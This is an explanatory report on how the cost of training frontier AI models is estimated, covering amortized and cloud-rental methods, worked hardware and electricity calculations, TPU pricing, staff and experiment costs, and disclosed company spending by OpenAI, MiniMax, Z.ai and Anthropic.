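# The rising dollar cost of training frontier AI systems

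## What the cost of a training run includes and where the figures come from

The training cost of an AI model is what its developer spends on the computation that produces it. For the largest models, this cost has grown by a factor of about 2.4 per year since 2016. Most developers don't disclose their costs, so the public figures are estimates. Many come from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that has collected data on AI models, chips and data centers since 2021. The central estimates are in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024), which covers 41 large models from late 2015 to the end of 2023. By 2025, the most advanced models cost hundreds of millions of dollars each to train, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025).

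### What a training run is

A language model consists largely of parameters, numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. To set these numbers during training, a computer feeds the model text, compares its guess at the next word with the actual next word, and adjusts the parameters so that the guess would have been slightly better. It repeats this over trillions of words. Every adjustment takes an enormous number of additions and multiplications, each of which is called a FLOP. Researchers measure the size of a run, its training compute, in FLOP.

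Developers spread a training run over thousands of specialised chips because no single chip could finish it in a useful time. The Our World in Data article *Scaling up* (2025) calculates that one high-end graphics card running at full capacity would have needed about 45,000 years to complete the largest run known in January 2025. Most developers use graphics processors (GPUs) from Nvidia, while Google uses its own chip, the TPU, which it does not sell.

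The natural unit for such work is the chip-hour, one chip in use for one hour. BLOOM, an open model from a research collaboration, took about 1.16 million chip-hours on 384 of Nvidia's A100 chips, or roughly four months. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, took 246 million chip-hours on the newer H100, which would take a cluster of 100,000 H100s more than three months.

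All these figures cover only the final training run, the one large computation that produces the model. They exclude earlier experiments and failed attempts.

Developers seldom publish what a training run cost. Cottier and colleagues could check their estimates against real costs for only two models, BLOOM and Meta's OPT-175B, for which both the cost and the computing resources were public. The reason is probably partly commercial, since a rival who knows the chips and the hours can work out the training compute. But often there is no single figure to publish. A company that trains on its own chips uses them for years, and the share of their price that belongs to one model depends on the accounting method. A company that rents chips does get an invoice, usually at a privately negotiated price.

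### Three costs of the same model

Cottier and colleagues estimated at least three different costs for training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. The highest is twenty times the lowest.

| Quantity | What it counts | Estimate for GPT-4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amortized cost of the final run | The value that the hardware loses during the run, plus electricity | $40 million |
| Development cost | The final run plus experiments, evaluation, fine-tuning and research staff | $90 million for hardware alone |
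| Acquisition cost | The full purchase price of the chips, servers and networking | $800 million |

GPT-4's amortized cost is far below the purchase price of its cluster because the cluster could still train other models or serve customers after the run. The amortized cost counts only the value the cluster lost during the run as better chips came onto the market, about a twentieth of the purchase price. This fraction varies with how long the run lasts and how old the chips are when it starts. Across the models in the study, acquisition costs are roughly 10 to 100 times amortized costs.

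Development cost covers all the work the developer did to produce the model. The $90 million covers the amortized hardware for that work, with staff and electricity as additional costs. The work includes fine-tuning, which is further training that adapts a model to its intended use.

The relevant figure depends on the question. A newcomer who wants to own a cluster capable of training GPT-4 would have to spend the $800 million. Someone asking whether the model earned back its cost needs the amortized figure or, better, the development cost. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, but that figure covers the whole company, so it is not comparable to GPT-4's $40 million.

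There are also two ways to price the final run. The amortized method adds the hardware's lost value to the electricity bill, while the cloud-price method multiplies chip-hours by the hourly price of renting a chip from a cloud company. The $40 million figure comes from the amortized method.

### Epoch's database and the 2024 paper

The cost figures draw on a database that researchers first built for a study of training compute and have extended ever since. Epoch AI's staff search academic papers, press releases and news reports, and an automated search looks for new models each week. By November 2026 the database listed 3,731 models, but most entries lack the data needed to estimate cost. Training compute is available for 38% of the models, the number of chips for 23% and the training time for 15%. Only 225 models, or 6%, have a cost figure.

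When a developer does not report the compute used for training, Epoch AI's staff estimate it, mostly by one of two methods described in *Estimation*. Both can be used for Meta's Llama 2 70B, one of the best-documented recent models. The first method uses chip-hours, of which Meta reported about 1.72 million. Multiplying those by the chip's peak speed, and assuming that the run achieved 40% of it, gives 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP. The second method uses the size of the model and its training data. Training takes about six operations per parameter for every token (a word or piece of a word), so 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens give 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP, within 10% of the first estimate.

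The figures for GPT-4 are much less certain. Epoch bases its compute estimate on secondhand reports about the hardware and the length of the run. It labels the estimate "Speculative", the lowest of the database's three confidence levels, which means it could be about thirty times too high or too low. Cottier and colleagues give a far narrower margin for the cost of models trained on GPUs, a factor of three or four, but even that makes the $40 million only a rough estimate.

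The paper's team started from 796 notable models, those that had advanced the state of the art, gathered many citations, drawn a million monthly users or mattered historically. They kept the 276 that had a compute estimate and a publication date between October 2015 and December 2023. From these they selected the frontier models, defined as those among the ten with the most training compute when they were released. (Epoch AI's current documentation uses the top five instead.) To price the runs, they collected 142 prices from 2015 to 2023 for 24 types of hardware, of which 52 were purchase prices and 90 were cloud rental prices.

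Stanford University's AI Index, a yearly report on the state of the field, funded the study with a grant, and two of the study's authors work on the index. The cloud-price estimates first appeared in its 2024 edition, so agreement between the AI Index and Epoch on those numbers does not independently confirm them.

The paper exists in two versions. Cottier and colleagues posted the first in May 2024, covering up to 45 models and giving 95% confidence intervals. The February 2025 revision replaces it, with 41 models and 90% intervals. It leaves out fine-tuned versions of other models on the list to avoid counting the same cost twice. The growth rate is 2.4 times a year in both versions. Its interval narrows from 2.0–3.1 to 2.0–2.9, which is no evidence of greater precision because a 90% interval is narrower than a 95% one on the same data. Both sets of numbers still circulate, partly because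 Epoch's own web summary, *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (2024), retains the old ones.

### How to read the Our World in Data chart

Our World in Data's chart *Hardware and energy cost to train notable AI systems* (2025) plots these estimates by each system's publication date, in constant 2023 dollars to adjust for general inflation. The costs are amortized and cover only the final training run. They include the value the hardware lost during that run and the electricity used, including power for cooling. The chart's short description, "The cost of developing the AI system", is misleading because the estimates exclude experiments and staff.

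The first edition of the data, Our World in Data's *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024), covered 45 systems from 8 December 2015 to 6 December 2023, the date of Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra. An update in October 2025 extended the series to 48 systems, from 2 December 2015 to 5 April 2025, the date of a preview of Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth. The update dropped Flan-PaLM, U-PaLM and Minerva, three models Google had built on its earlier PaLM, in line with the revised paper's rule about fine-tuned versions.

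The data in Our World in Data's chart appear to end in April 2025. In November 2026 the chart's web address led to the article *Scaling up* instead, and it is unclear whether the chart has been withdrawn or only moved. The site's current interactive chart, *Notable AI models*, covers compute, parameters and training data, but not costs.

Sources differ on which price index was used to adjust the costs for inflation. Our World in Data's chart notes list the US Consumer Price Index, which measures the prices households pay. The paper's code repository, Epoch AI's *training-cost-trends*, instead contains PCU518210518210, a US producer price index for data processing and hosting services. Neither the paper's main text nor the database documentation specifies an index. The producer index is more likely because the repository holds the code behind the estimates, but no published source confirms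 this. The choice hardly affects the trend, since US consumer prices rose by a little over a quarter between 2016 and 2023, while growth of 2.4 times a year multiplies a cost by more than 400 over the same seven years.

### Why the figure is watched

People care about the cost of a training run largely because of what it implies about who can build the best models. Cottier and colleagues argue that if costs keep rising at the historical rate, only a few large companies and government institutions will be able to pay for frontier models, and academia and the wider society will have less influence on how the technology develops. They note that a small number of developers could coordinate more easily on responsible practice, but they worry about a lack of public oversight.

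According to Epoch AI, five cloud companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) finds that the share held by governments and academia is shrinking, and projects that the leading cluster of 2030 will cost $200 billion in hardware if the trend holds. That is the cost of buying the hardware, and it is 250 times what the hardware for GPT-4 cost to buy. A developer can avoid this cost by renting, but still has to pay for the run.

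Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, accept that the leaders may go on outspending everyone else. They doubt that the money will keep buying a large lead. Their argument starts from loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, and from an empirical law that relates it to compute:

L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

Here C is training compute in FLOP, and 1.7 is a floor that no amount of compute gets below. Because the exponent is small, halving the distance to the floor takes about a hundred times more compute.

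Two hypothetical developers both start with $1,000. The "meek" one never spends more than that, but each year chips give 1.4 times as much computation per dollar and better algorithms multiply the effect by 2.8, so its effective compute still grows almost fourfold a year. The rich one benefits from the same progress and also multiplies its spending by about 3.6 each year. With these constants, the rich developer's advantage in loss peaks at about 0.2 after a little over three years, then narrows because both models are approaching the same minimum loss. By the tenth year the gap is about 0.09, although the rich developer is then spending more than 300,000 times as much. Under an older version of the scaling law, the gap peaks at about ten years.

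The evidence for this convergence is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues found that models that are cheap to run had caught up remarkably with the best ones on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. But this result concerns the price of using a model, and a rich developer may well have used an expensive model to help train the cheap one. The researchers had only parameter counts as a rough proxy for training budgets, and those data were inconclusive but weakly suggested that the gap was constant or growing.

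The argument also depends on assumptions that could fail. Its equations give both developers the same algorithmic progress, which requires the leaders' discoveries to spread quickly. And models with similar average loss can differ greatly in ability. Little of the world's text involves arithmetic, so a model that cannot add has only a slightly higher average loss than one that can.

Cottier and colleagues could be right about who can afford to train frontier models even if Gundlach and colleagues are right that doing so brings a shrinking advantage. A bigger problem for the second claim is that it may not apply to the kind of training behind the fastest recent progress. The claim concerns models that learn to imitate a fixed body of human text, and Gundlach and colleagues say they are uncertain whether it extends to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own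 attempts. Developers rely on that method for reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. Since the first of these appeared in September 2024, the best score on Epoch's index of model capabilities has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models of the older kind, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026).

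## How the hardware and energy cost of one run is calculated

The amortized method calculates the cost of a run by adding the hardware's lost value to the cost of electricity. The arithmetic is simple, but most of the inputs are estimates, and a hypothetical example helps show which ones matter. Suppose a company buys 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips at $15,000 each and, one year later, uses all of them for a 90-day training run.

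### From chips to a cluster

The chips alone cost $150 million. They also have to be installed in servers, which add ordinary processors, memory and fast links between neighbouring chips. Cottier and colleagues estimated this extra cost by comparing the price of Nvidia's eight-chip servers with the price of eight single chips. The server cost 1.54 times as much as its chips for the P100, 1.69 times for the V100 and 1.66 times for the A100. For all other chips they used the average, about 1.64.

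The servers then need a network to connect them. In Nvidia's reference design for a cluster of H100s, the network takes 19% to 20% of the total cost. Cottier and colleagues assumed 19% for every cluster, which means multiplying the cost of the servers by 100/81, or about 1.23. For the example this gives:

$15,000 × 1.66 × 1.23 ≈ $30,600 per chip

The whole cluster therefore costs about $306 million, roughly twice the price of its chips.

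Both factors are approximate. A hardware expert whom Cottier and colleagues consulted put the network at 10% to 20% of the cost of A100 clusters. The server premium may be smaller for newer chips. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which documents its chip sales estimates, cites a breakdown in which an eight-chip H100 server sells for about 38% more than its chips. With a server factor of 1.4 instead of 1.66, the cluster in the example would cost $258 million.

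### The value lost before and during the run

Chips lose value mainly as better ones appear, so Cottier and colleagues set the rate of depreciation equal to the rate at which GPUs had been improving in performance per dollar, 0.14 orders of magnitude a year. That is a factor of 1.38, so a chip loses about 28% of its value in a year. The first formula gives its value on the day training starts:

start value per chip = purchase cost per chip ÷ 10^(0.14 × years since the hardware became available)

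After one year, each chip's value has fallen from $30,600 to about $22,200, or $222 million for the cluster. The $84 million lost in that year is not part of the run's cost. It should count toward the cost of any other work the company did on the cluster that year, but if the chips sat idle, no model's estimate includes it.

The second formula gives the value lost during training:

amortized hardware cost ≈ start value per chip × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.14 × ln 10

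The middle term converts chip-hours into chip-years, since a year has 8,760 hours. The last two terms multiply to 0.32, the share of its value that a chip would lose in a year if it kept losing value at its initial pace. In the example, 10,000 chips running for 90 days use 21.6 million chip-hours, or 2,466 chip-years, and the hardware cost is about $17.6 million.

This is a straight-line approximation to an exponential decline. The exact calculation gives $17.0 million. Even for a run of a full year, the approximation gives a decline of 32%, compared with 28% for the exact calculation. Cottier and colleagues accepted this small error because the exact calculation requires both the number of chips and the length of the run, and developers often publish neither. Chip-hours are easier to estimate, by dividing the training compute by the speed the chips achieved.

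The dates are often guesses too. Outsiders usually don't know when a company received its chips, so for GPUs the researchers assumed delivery 90 days after that type of GPU first went on sale. Where the start of training was unknown, they took the publication date and subtracted 60 days for evaluation and writing, then subtracted the length of the run, or 33 days if that was also unknown. Other reasonable assumptions about these dates lowered the cost estimates by 4% or raised them by 10% on average.

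The calculation leaves out broken chips. The team that trained BLOOM saw one or two failures a week on its 384 A100s. Even if every failure had destroyed a chip, the average chip would have lasted 3.7 years at two failures a week, and Nvidia's warranty covers defects.

Writing off the hardware evenly over its lifespan, a more familiar accounting method, gives a similar answer. Epoch AI puts the typical lifespan of an AI chip at three to six years. If the company wrote off its $306 million over three years, the 90 days would cost $25 million, and over six years, $13 million. The $17.6 million falls within that range.

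### Electricity and the shares of the total

The energy cost is a product of five numbers:

energy cost = electricity price × power rating × average draw × data center overhead × chip-hours

The power rating is the maximum sustained draw of a chip and its share of the server. Chips seldom run at that maximum, so Cottier and colleagues assumed that GPUs draw 75% of it on average and TPUs 43%. The overhead for cooling and distributing power inside the building adds 10% in the data centers of the largest cloud and internet companies and 25% elsewhere. For the electricity price, the researchers used the average that industrial customers paid in the year the model was published.

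If each chip in the example is rated at 0.8 kilowatts, overhead is 10% and electricity costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the run uses about 14 million kilowatt-hours, which cost $1.1 million. Hardware and electricity together cost just under $19 million.

| Part of the cost | Average for frontier models | Worked example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI chips | 44% | 46% |
| Other server parts | 29% | 30% |
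| Network between servers | 17% | 18% |
| Electricity | 9% | 6% |

The close match does not confirm the method, because most of the breakdown follows from the method's assumptions. The network's share comes from the fixed 19%, and the split between chips and other server parts is based on the three price comparisons. Only the electricity share varies much with the details of the run.

### What a TPU costs Google

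Google did not sell its TPUs in the years the estimates cover, so there was no purchase price for the first step. Cottier and colleagues instead made a low and a high estimate for each TPU version and combined them.

The low estimate for Google's TPU v4 starts from the cost of manufacturing Nvidia's H100 with its server, about $8,665 per chip. It takes 28% of that cost, because the TPU v4 has 28% of the H100's performance. It then multiplies the result by 1.48, because the TPU v4 came out earlier and the cost of a given amount of performance is assumed to fall at the usual rate of 0.14 orders of magnitude a year. This gives about $3,600, and removing the server leaves about $2,200 for the chip. That is probably too low, since it omits research and development and the cost of designing the chip jointly with Broadcom, Google's supplier.

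The high estimate is the price of a GPU with the same performance, about $12,100, which includes a markup that Google does not pay. It is more than five times the low estimate. Cottier and colleagues took the geometric mean of the two (the square root of their product), which is about $5,200 for v4. The results for versions 1 to 3 are between $5,000 and $5,500, hence the rule of thumb that a TPU costs Google about $5,000.

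Later work suggests that this was too high for v4. Epoch AI now estimates what Google pays Broadcom by adding up the cost of the parts and applying Broadcom's reported profit margin. The result for v4 is $3,400, with a range of $2,700 to $4,500. Using this estimate would cut the hardware cost of a model trained on v4 chips by about a third. The same estimates put v5p at $6,000 and v7 at $12,000, so a single figure no longer works for all versions. Google and Broadcom have recently begun selling TPUs directly to other companies, according to Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar*, so better evidence may become available.

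### The same run at rental prices

The cloud-price method needs only the chip-hours and an hourly rate, but the rate is hard to choose. Cottier and colleagues looked for the price of the right chip at the cloud company the developer most likely used, as close as possible to the date when the developer would have arranged the hardware. They used the price for a three-year commitment, even though few runs last more than a few months, because the quotes they got from cloud companies could be well below public prices and the three-year rate seemed closest to what a developer would actually pay.

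Their estimate for BLOOM, published in 2022, implies about $1.71 per A100-hour. At that rate, the example's 21.6 million chip-hours would cost $37 million, about twice the amortized figure. More recent prices from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, depend heavily on the contract. AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing* lists A100s reserved in advance at $1.475 an hour, and Vantage's *p4d.24xlarge*, a price-comparison page for Amazon's eight-chip A100 server, gives the on-demand and three-year rates.

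| Rental rate | Price per A100-hour | Cost of the example run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon, three-year commitment | $1.17 | $25 million |
| Amazon, reserved in advance | $1.475 | $32 million |
| Implied by the BLOOM estimate | $1.71 | $37 million |
| Amazon, on demand | $2.74 | $59 million |

The A100 is now several years old, so the Amazon prices probably understate what a customer would have paid when the chip was nearly new. Amazon cut its on-demand A100 price by 33% in June 2025 (AWS, 2025).

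Cloud-price estimates for the frontier models are on average about twice as high as amortized ones. Cottier and colleagues regard them as overestimates, because the leading developers mostly own their chips or rent them under private agreements at lower prices. That surely explains part of the gap, but a cloud company also has to recover costs that the amortized method leaves out: the building, the people who run and maintain the data center, and interest on the money that paid for the hardware. If the company in the example had borrowed the $222 million that its cluster was worth at the start of training, at an assumed 8% a year, 90 days of interest would add more than $4 million, about a quarter of the hardware cost. Some of the gap therefore consists of costs that an owner also pays, although no published estimate separates them from the cloud company's profit.

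Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) contains the best-known cloud-price estimates. They range from $670 for the original 2017 Transformer, the design behind today's language models, to $192 million for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, with GPT-4 at $79 million and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B at $170 million. The amortized estimates are lower, at $40 million for GPT-4 and $30 million for Gemini Ultra. The cloud-price estimate is therefore about twice the amortized one for GPT-4 and more than six times the amortized one for Gemini Ultra. The choice of method also changes the ranking, since Gemini Ultra cost more than twice as much as GPT-4 at rental prices but less by the amortized method.

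The gap is wider because Google gets TPUs at close to production cost, while the rental price reflects what customers will pay. Current prices show the same pattern. Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026) gives an on-demand price of $2.70 an hour for a TPU v6e, a chip for which Google pays about $4,100 by Epoch AI's estimate. At that rate, nine weeks of rent equals the price of the chip. An H100 cost about $26,000 in 2025 and rented for $2.82 an hour in January 2026, according to an index in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, so it takes more than a year of rent to equal its price. The comparison is loose because the TPU rental price is a list price and neither chip price includes the server or the network, but those differences are unlikely to account for a factor of six. For Gemini Ultra, then, $192 million is closer to what an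 outsider would have paid to rent the chips, and $30 million is closer to what the run cost Google.

Newer models will be harder to price by either method. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose training duration for several of their most compute-intensive models. The report's chapter on research and development has no section on training costs.

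### How accurate the estimates are

The two models with known costs, BLOOM and OPT-175B, allow a limited check of the two methods. Cottier and colleagues estimate that BLOOM's final run cost $0.8 million to $0.9 million by the amortized method and $2 million by the cloud-price method. BLOOM's developers reported spending about $3 million on the whole project, and the final run used 37% of the project's energy. If spending was proportional to energy, the run cost about $1.2 million, between the two estimates and closer to the amortized one.

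The estimates for OPT-175B were less accurate. Its training logbook records 793.5 hours at about $2,500 an hour, or $1.98 million. The cloud-price estimate of $1.5 million was 25% too low, and the amortized estimate of $0.7 million was 65% too low. The amortized estimate was below the reported cost for both models, but two models are too few to establish a bias, especially since these runs cost only one or two million dollars and neither used TPUs.

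Stanford HAI reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, indicated that training GPT-4 cost more than $100 million. That is above both estimates for the final run, but he may also have been counting experiments and staff.

To measure the uncertainty in the estimates, Cottier and colleagues assigned a range to each input, drew values from those ranges many times and calculated the spread of the results. The 90% interval runs from 0.3 to 4 times the amortized estimate for models trained on GPUs, and from 0.2 to 5 times for those trained on TPUs. The main sources of error are the number of chip-hours, which may be off by a factor of three, and the chip price, which may be off by a factor of two for GPUs and four for TPUs. The resulting range for GPT-4 is $12 million to $160 million, which easily includes the cloud-price estimate. The range for Gemini Ultra is $6 million to $150 million,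 which excludes the $192 million figure. Uncertainty about the inputs is therefore unlikely to explain the gap between the two Gemini Ultra figures, which fits the view that they measure different things.

The depreciation rate has a modest effect on the estimated costs. When Cottier and colleagues lowered it from 0.14 to 0.10 orders of magnitude a year, costs fell by 15% on average, and at 0.18 they rose by 10%. Even an extreme rate of 0.3 raised them by only 30%. At a faster rate, chips lose a larger share of their value during the run, but they are also worth less when it begins. For chips about three years old, these two effects almost cancel out when the rate changes slightly from 0.14. The chips in the example are only a year old, so the first effect is stronger, and a rate of 0.3 would raise the hardware cost from $17.6 million to $26 million.

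The figure of 0.14 could be too low because it measures performance at 32-bit precision, meaning that the chip stores each number in 32 binary digits. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) points out that modern training mostly uses shorter numbers, which chips process faster. Chips have improved especially quickly at such calculations. In a newer estimate, Epoch AI adjusts for precision and weights each chip by how much buyers spent on it. It finds that performance per dollar improved by 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, or 0.17 orders of magnitude a year. The 90% interval is 36% to 66%, which just includes the older rate of 38% a year. With 0.17, the hardware cost in the example would be $20 million.

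Any constant growth rate is a simplification. The same data show growth of only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then a rough doubling each year as buyers moved to Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation of chips. Estimates that assume a constant rate are probably too high for runs in the slow period and too low for runs during the faster growth that followed.

Rental prices indicate how the market values an ageing chip, and for a while they fell at about the 28% a year that the formula implies. The SemiAnalysis index for the H100 dropped by 38% between the first quarters of 2024 and 2025, and by another 22% by January 2026. Then demand outran the supply of new chips. Contract prices rose from $1.45–$1.95 an hour in October 2025 to $2.10–$2.70 in April 2026. *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026), published on the Korean news site iNews24, reported that the H100 rented for $3.28 an hour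 on the trading platform Ornn in September 2026, 22% more than a month before. Rents on Ornn are volatile, so one month's rise is weak evidence. But an old chip can gain value in a shortage like this, while the amortized method still reduces its value by 28% a year.

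## What experiments, staff and data add to the bill

The amortized and cloud-price methods cover only the final training run. To estimate the whole development cost, Cottier and colleagues used a third method. It takes more work and requires a list of the people involved, so they applied it to only four models: GPT-3 (GPT-4's predecessor from 2020), Meta's OPT-175B (an attempt to replicate GPT-3), GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra.

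### Experiments and failed runs

Before the final run, developers train smaller models, test variations and abandon some attempts. Cottier and colleagues account for this work, as well as evaluation and fine-tuning, by multiplying the compute of the final run by a single factor. They estimate that factor at between 1.2 and 4, with a median of 2.2, which roughly explains the increase from $40 million to $90 million for GPT-4.

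The factor is based on a few cases. OpenAI trained smaller versions of GPT-3 with a combined 4.5 × 10²² FLOP, about 14% of the compute of the final run. This gives a lower bound of 1.14, and the true factor is almost certainly higher because that figure leaves out failures and other experiments. For BLOOM, smaller models took about 63% of the total compute, so the total was 2.7 times the final run. OPT-175B's developers put their total cost at roughly twice that of the largest run. One study estimated that experiments across Meta's AI infrastructure used half as much compute as training, a factor of 1.5, but it counted some tuning and retraining as training. The upper end of 4 allows for a developer that needs several large experiments before the final run, and is not based on any particular model.

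All the models in this evidence date from 2022 or earlier, and more recent company accounts point to a larger factor.

### Staff

The staff estimate is a product of four numbers:

staff cost = contributors × share of working time × annual pay × years of development

Cottier and colleagues took the number of contributors from the paper describing each model. Outsiders don't know how much time each person gave, so for every model except Gemini Ultra, they assumed 5% to 80% of full time, with a median of 20%. They based pay on two websites that collect salary data. Base salaries were about $150,000, and they added 25% to 40% for taxes and benefits and $35,000 to $490,000 a year in company shares. The median total is $330,000 per person per year. At these medians, GPT-4's 284 listed contributors equal about 57 full-time staff, who would cost $19 million for each year of development.

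| Part of the development cost | Equity included | Equity excluded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Research and development staff | 29–49% | 19–33% |
| Hardware (amortized) | 47–64% | 61–76% |
| Electricity | 2–6% | 2–7% |

Hardware costs over the whole of development rose from $4 million for GPT-3 to $90 million for GPT-4. Hardware makes up at most 64% of the total, so GPT-4 cost at least $140 million to develop, consistent with Sam Altman's remark that it cost more than $100 million.

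Gemini Ultra has the highest staff share, 49%, but this figure is doubtful. Google's paper lists 941 contributors, more than three times as many as OpenAI listed for GPT-4. Cottier and colleagues assumed that workloads varied by role, and that the 428 people listed simply as "Contributors" spent only about 1% of full time on the model, but they think the estimate may still be too high. Google also gets its TPUs cheaply, which lowers the hardware cost and raises the staff share.

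The staff share changed little between GPT-3 and GPT-4, but this is weak evidence of a stable pattern. Hardware costs rose more than twentyfold, while the number of listed contributors rose only elevenfold, from 25 to 284. The estimates assume the same pay and workload for both models, so the rest of the increase in staff cost probably comes from a longer development period, whose length is uncertain. The value of equity in a young company, such as early OpenAI, is also uncertain. Four models from three companies can't establish a trend, and Cottier and colleagues warn against extrapolating from them.

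### The labor behind the training data

None of these estimates includes the cost of acquiring training data, most of which developers have collected from the public internet for almost nothing. *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (Kandpal and Raffel, 2025) estimates what it would cost to pay people to write the training text of 64 language models from scratch. It assumes that a writer produces 30 words a minute, with virtually no time to think, and earns $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. At that rate, a trillion words would cost about $2.1 billion.

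Even at this rate, the text would cost at least ten times as much as the training run for every model studied, and about 300 times as much for GPT-4. The assumptions are deliberately low. The same method values the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* at $85,560, but its 15th edition cost $32 million to produce, excluding printing.

Almost nobody pays this price. Publishers and platforms such as The Atlantic, Vox Media and Reddit have signed licensing deals, but Kandpal and Raffel know of no compensation for people whose writing was scraped from the web. The bill would exceed a year's revenue for three of the ten companies they examined. Their figure supports an argument about what developers owe, so it shouldn't be counted as spending.

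The cost of rewriting the training text can also be disputed as a measure of what AI developers owe. Kandpal and Raffel discuss the objection that an engineer who learns from a public blog post owes its author nothing, and the worry that compulsory payment would leave only the richest companies able to train large models. The cost of rewriting a text is also a poor guide to the price of a licence, because the text already exists and licensing it takes its author little time, although the author may lose income to a model that competes with them. The actual spending that development-cost estimates leave out is narrower, mainly licence fees and the wages of people hired to write or label examples.

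### DeepSeek-V3's $5.6 million

In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model called V3 and reported a training cost of $5.576 million. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) uses the cloud-price method, multiplying 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The chips were Nvidia H800s, a variant of the H100 with slower memory and slower links between chips. Nearly all the hours went to the main training on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took a cluster of 2,048 chips less than two months. DeepSeek states in the report that the figure excludes earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. The calculation also omits staff costs.

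The figure is plausible as the price of a final run. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, so the rule of six operations per active parameter per token gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) estimates 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP by another method and predicts 2.5 million chip-hours, about 10% below the reported number.

Comparing DeepSeek-V3's $5.6 million with figures that may cover more can be misleading. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models, compares it with $50–100 million for GPT-4 and calls DeepSeek-V3 significantly more cost-efficient. But the upper end of that range resembles Altman's figure, which may include experiments and staff. The AI Index's cloud-price estimate of $79 million for GPT-4's final run is a fairer comparison.

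On that basis DeepSeek's run was still 14 times cheaper, but it came 21 months later. Gundlach and colleagues assume progress of almost fourfold a year, which would cut the cost of a given result about elevenfold in 21 months, so ordinary progress could explain most of the difference.

### Company accounts

Other companies' spending gives an idea of how much a final-run figure leaves out. Epoch AI estimated how OpenAI divided its compute spending in 2024, when it rented nearly all its chips. Press reports based on documents shown to investors put the company's spending at $3 billion for training and $1.8 billion for inference, or running finished models for users. They also listed $1 billion for research, as one year's share of a cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch assumed this meant two years, which gives $2 billion of research spending in 2024. It then combined research with training,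 because it is unclear how OpenAI separates the two. The result is about $5 billion for research and development (R&D) and $2 billion for serving users.

Next they priced the final training runs of the models that OpenAI released or announced up to the end of March 2025. The largest was GPT-4.5, for which they assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 an hour. The middle of those ranges gives about $400 million. All the final runs together cost about $500 million, a tenth of the R&D total. The rest went to experiments, generating synthetic data, basic research and other development work. These numbers are rough because the investor documents date from September 2024 and include projections for the last quarter of that year.

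In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) made the same comparison for MiniMax and Z.ai, two smaller Chinese developers that disclosed their R&D compute spending when they went public in January 2026.

| Company | Period | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs | Total as a multiple of final runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | 10.4 |
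| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | 4.4 |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | 8.1 |

All three multiples are above 4, the upper end of the range that Cottier and colleagues used. The comparison is inexact because a company's R&D spending includes research for later models and models it never releases, and because the multiples are in dollars, whereas the earlier factor is in FLOP. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs, so the multiples would be lower in FLOP. Even so, a median of 2.2 looks too low for recent models. If DeepSeek had divided its spending as MiniMax and Z.ai did, a final run of $5.6 million would imply $25 million to $45 million of R&D compute.

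DeepSeek may have needed less than that, because a company behind the frontier can copy what worked for the leaders and skip some experiments. The high share MiniMax spent on final runs fits this idea, but Z.ai's share doesn't. MiniMax's share also falls to about 12% without its Hailuo video models, whose training cost is especially uncertain. Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive.

Anthropic's accounts are more recent, and the sums are much larger. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its planned share sale, on October 26. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), the filing puts that expense at $8.945 billion for the first half of 2026, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier. Lorica's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026) points out that Anthropic's compute figures include training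 new models as well as serving customers. The total therefore does not show research spending separately.

Anthropic reports a "compute efficiency" ratio, which divides revenue by compute cost. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, reports a ratio of 2.08 for the second quarter, from $11.6 billion of revenue and $5.6 billion of compute. The ratio would rise if Anthropic sold more or trained less, so it doesn't show how much the company spends on training. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026), in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, object that the company also doesn't disclose how much it pays Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

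Any split would depend partly on how Anthropic assigns shared costs. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company runs its work on several types of chip at several cloud providers, and uses its own software to decide where each workload runs. The same chip may be used to train a model one week and to answer customers' questions the next.

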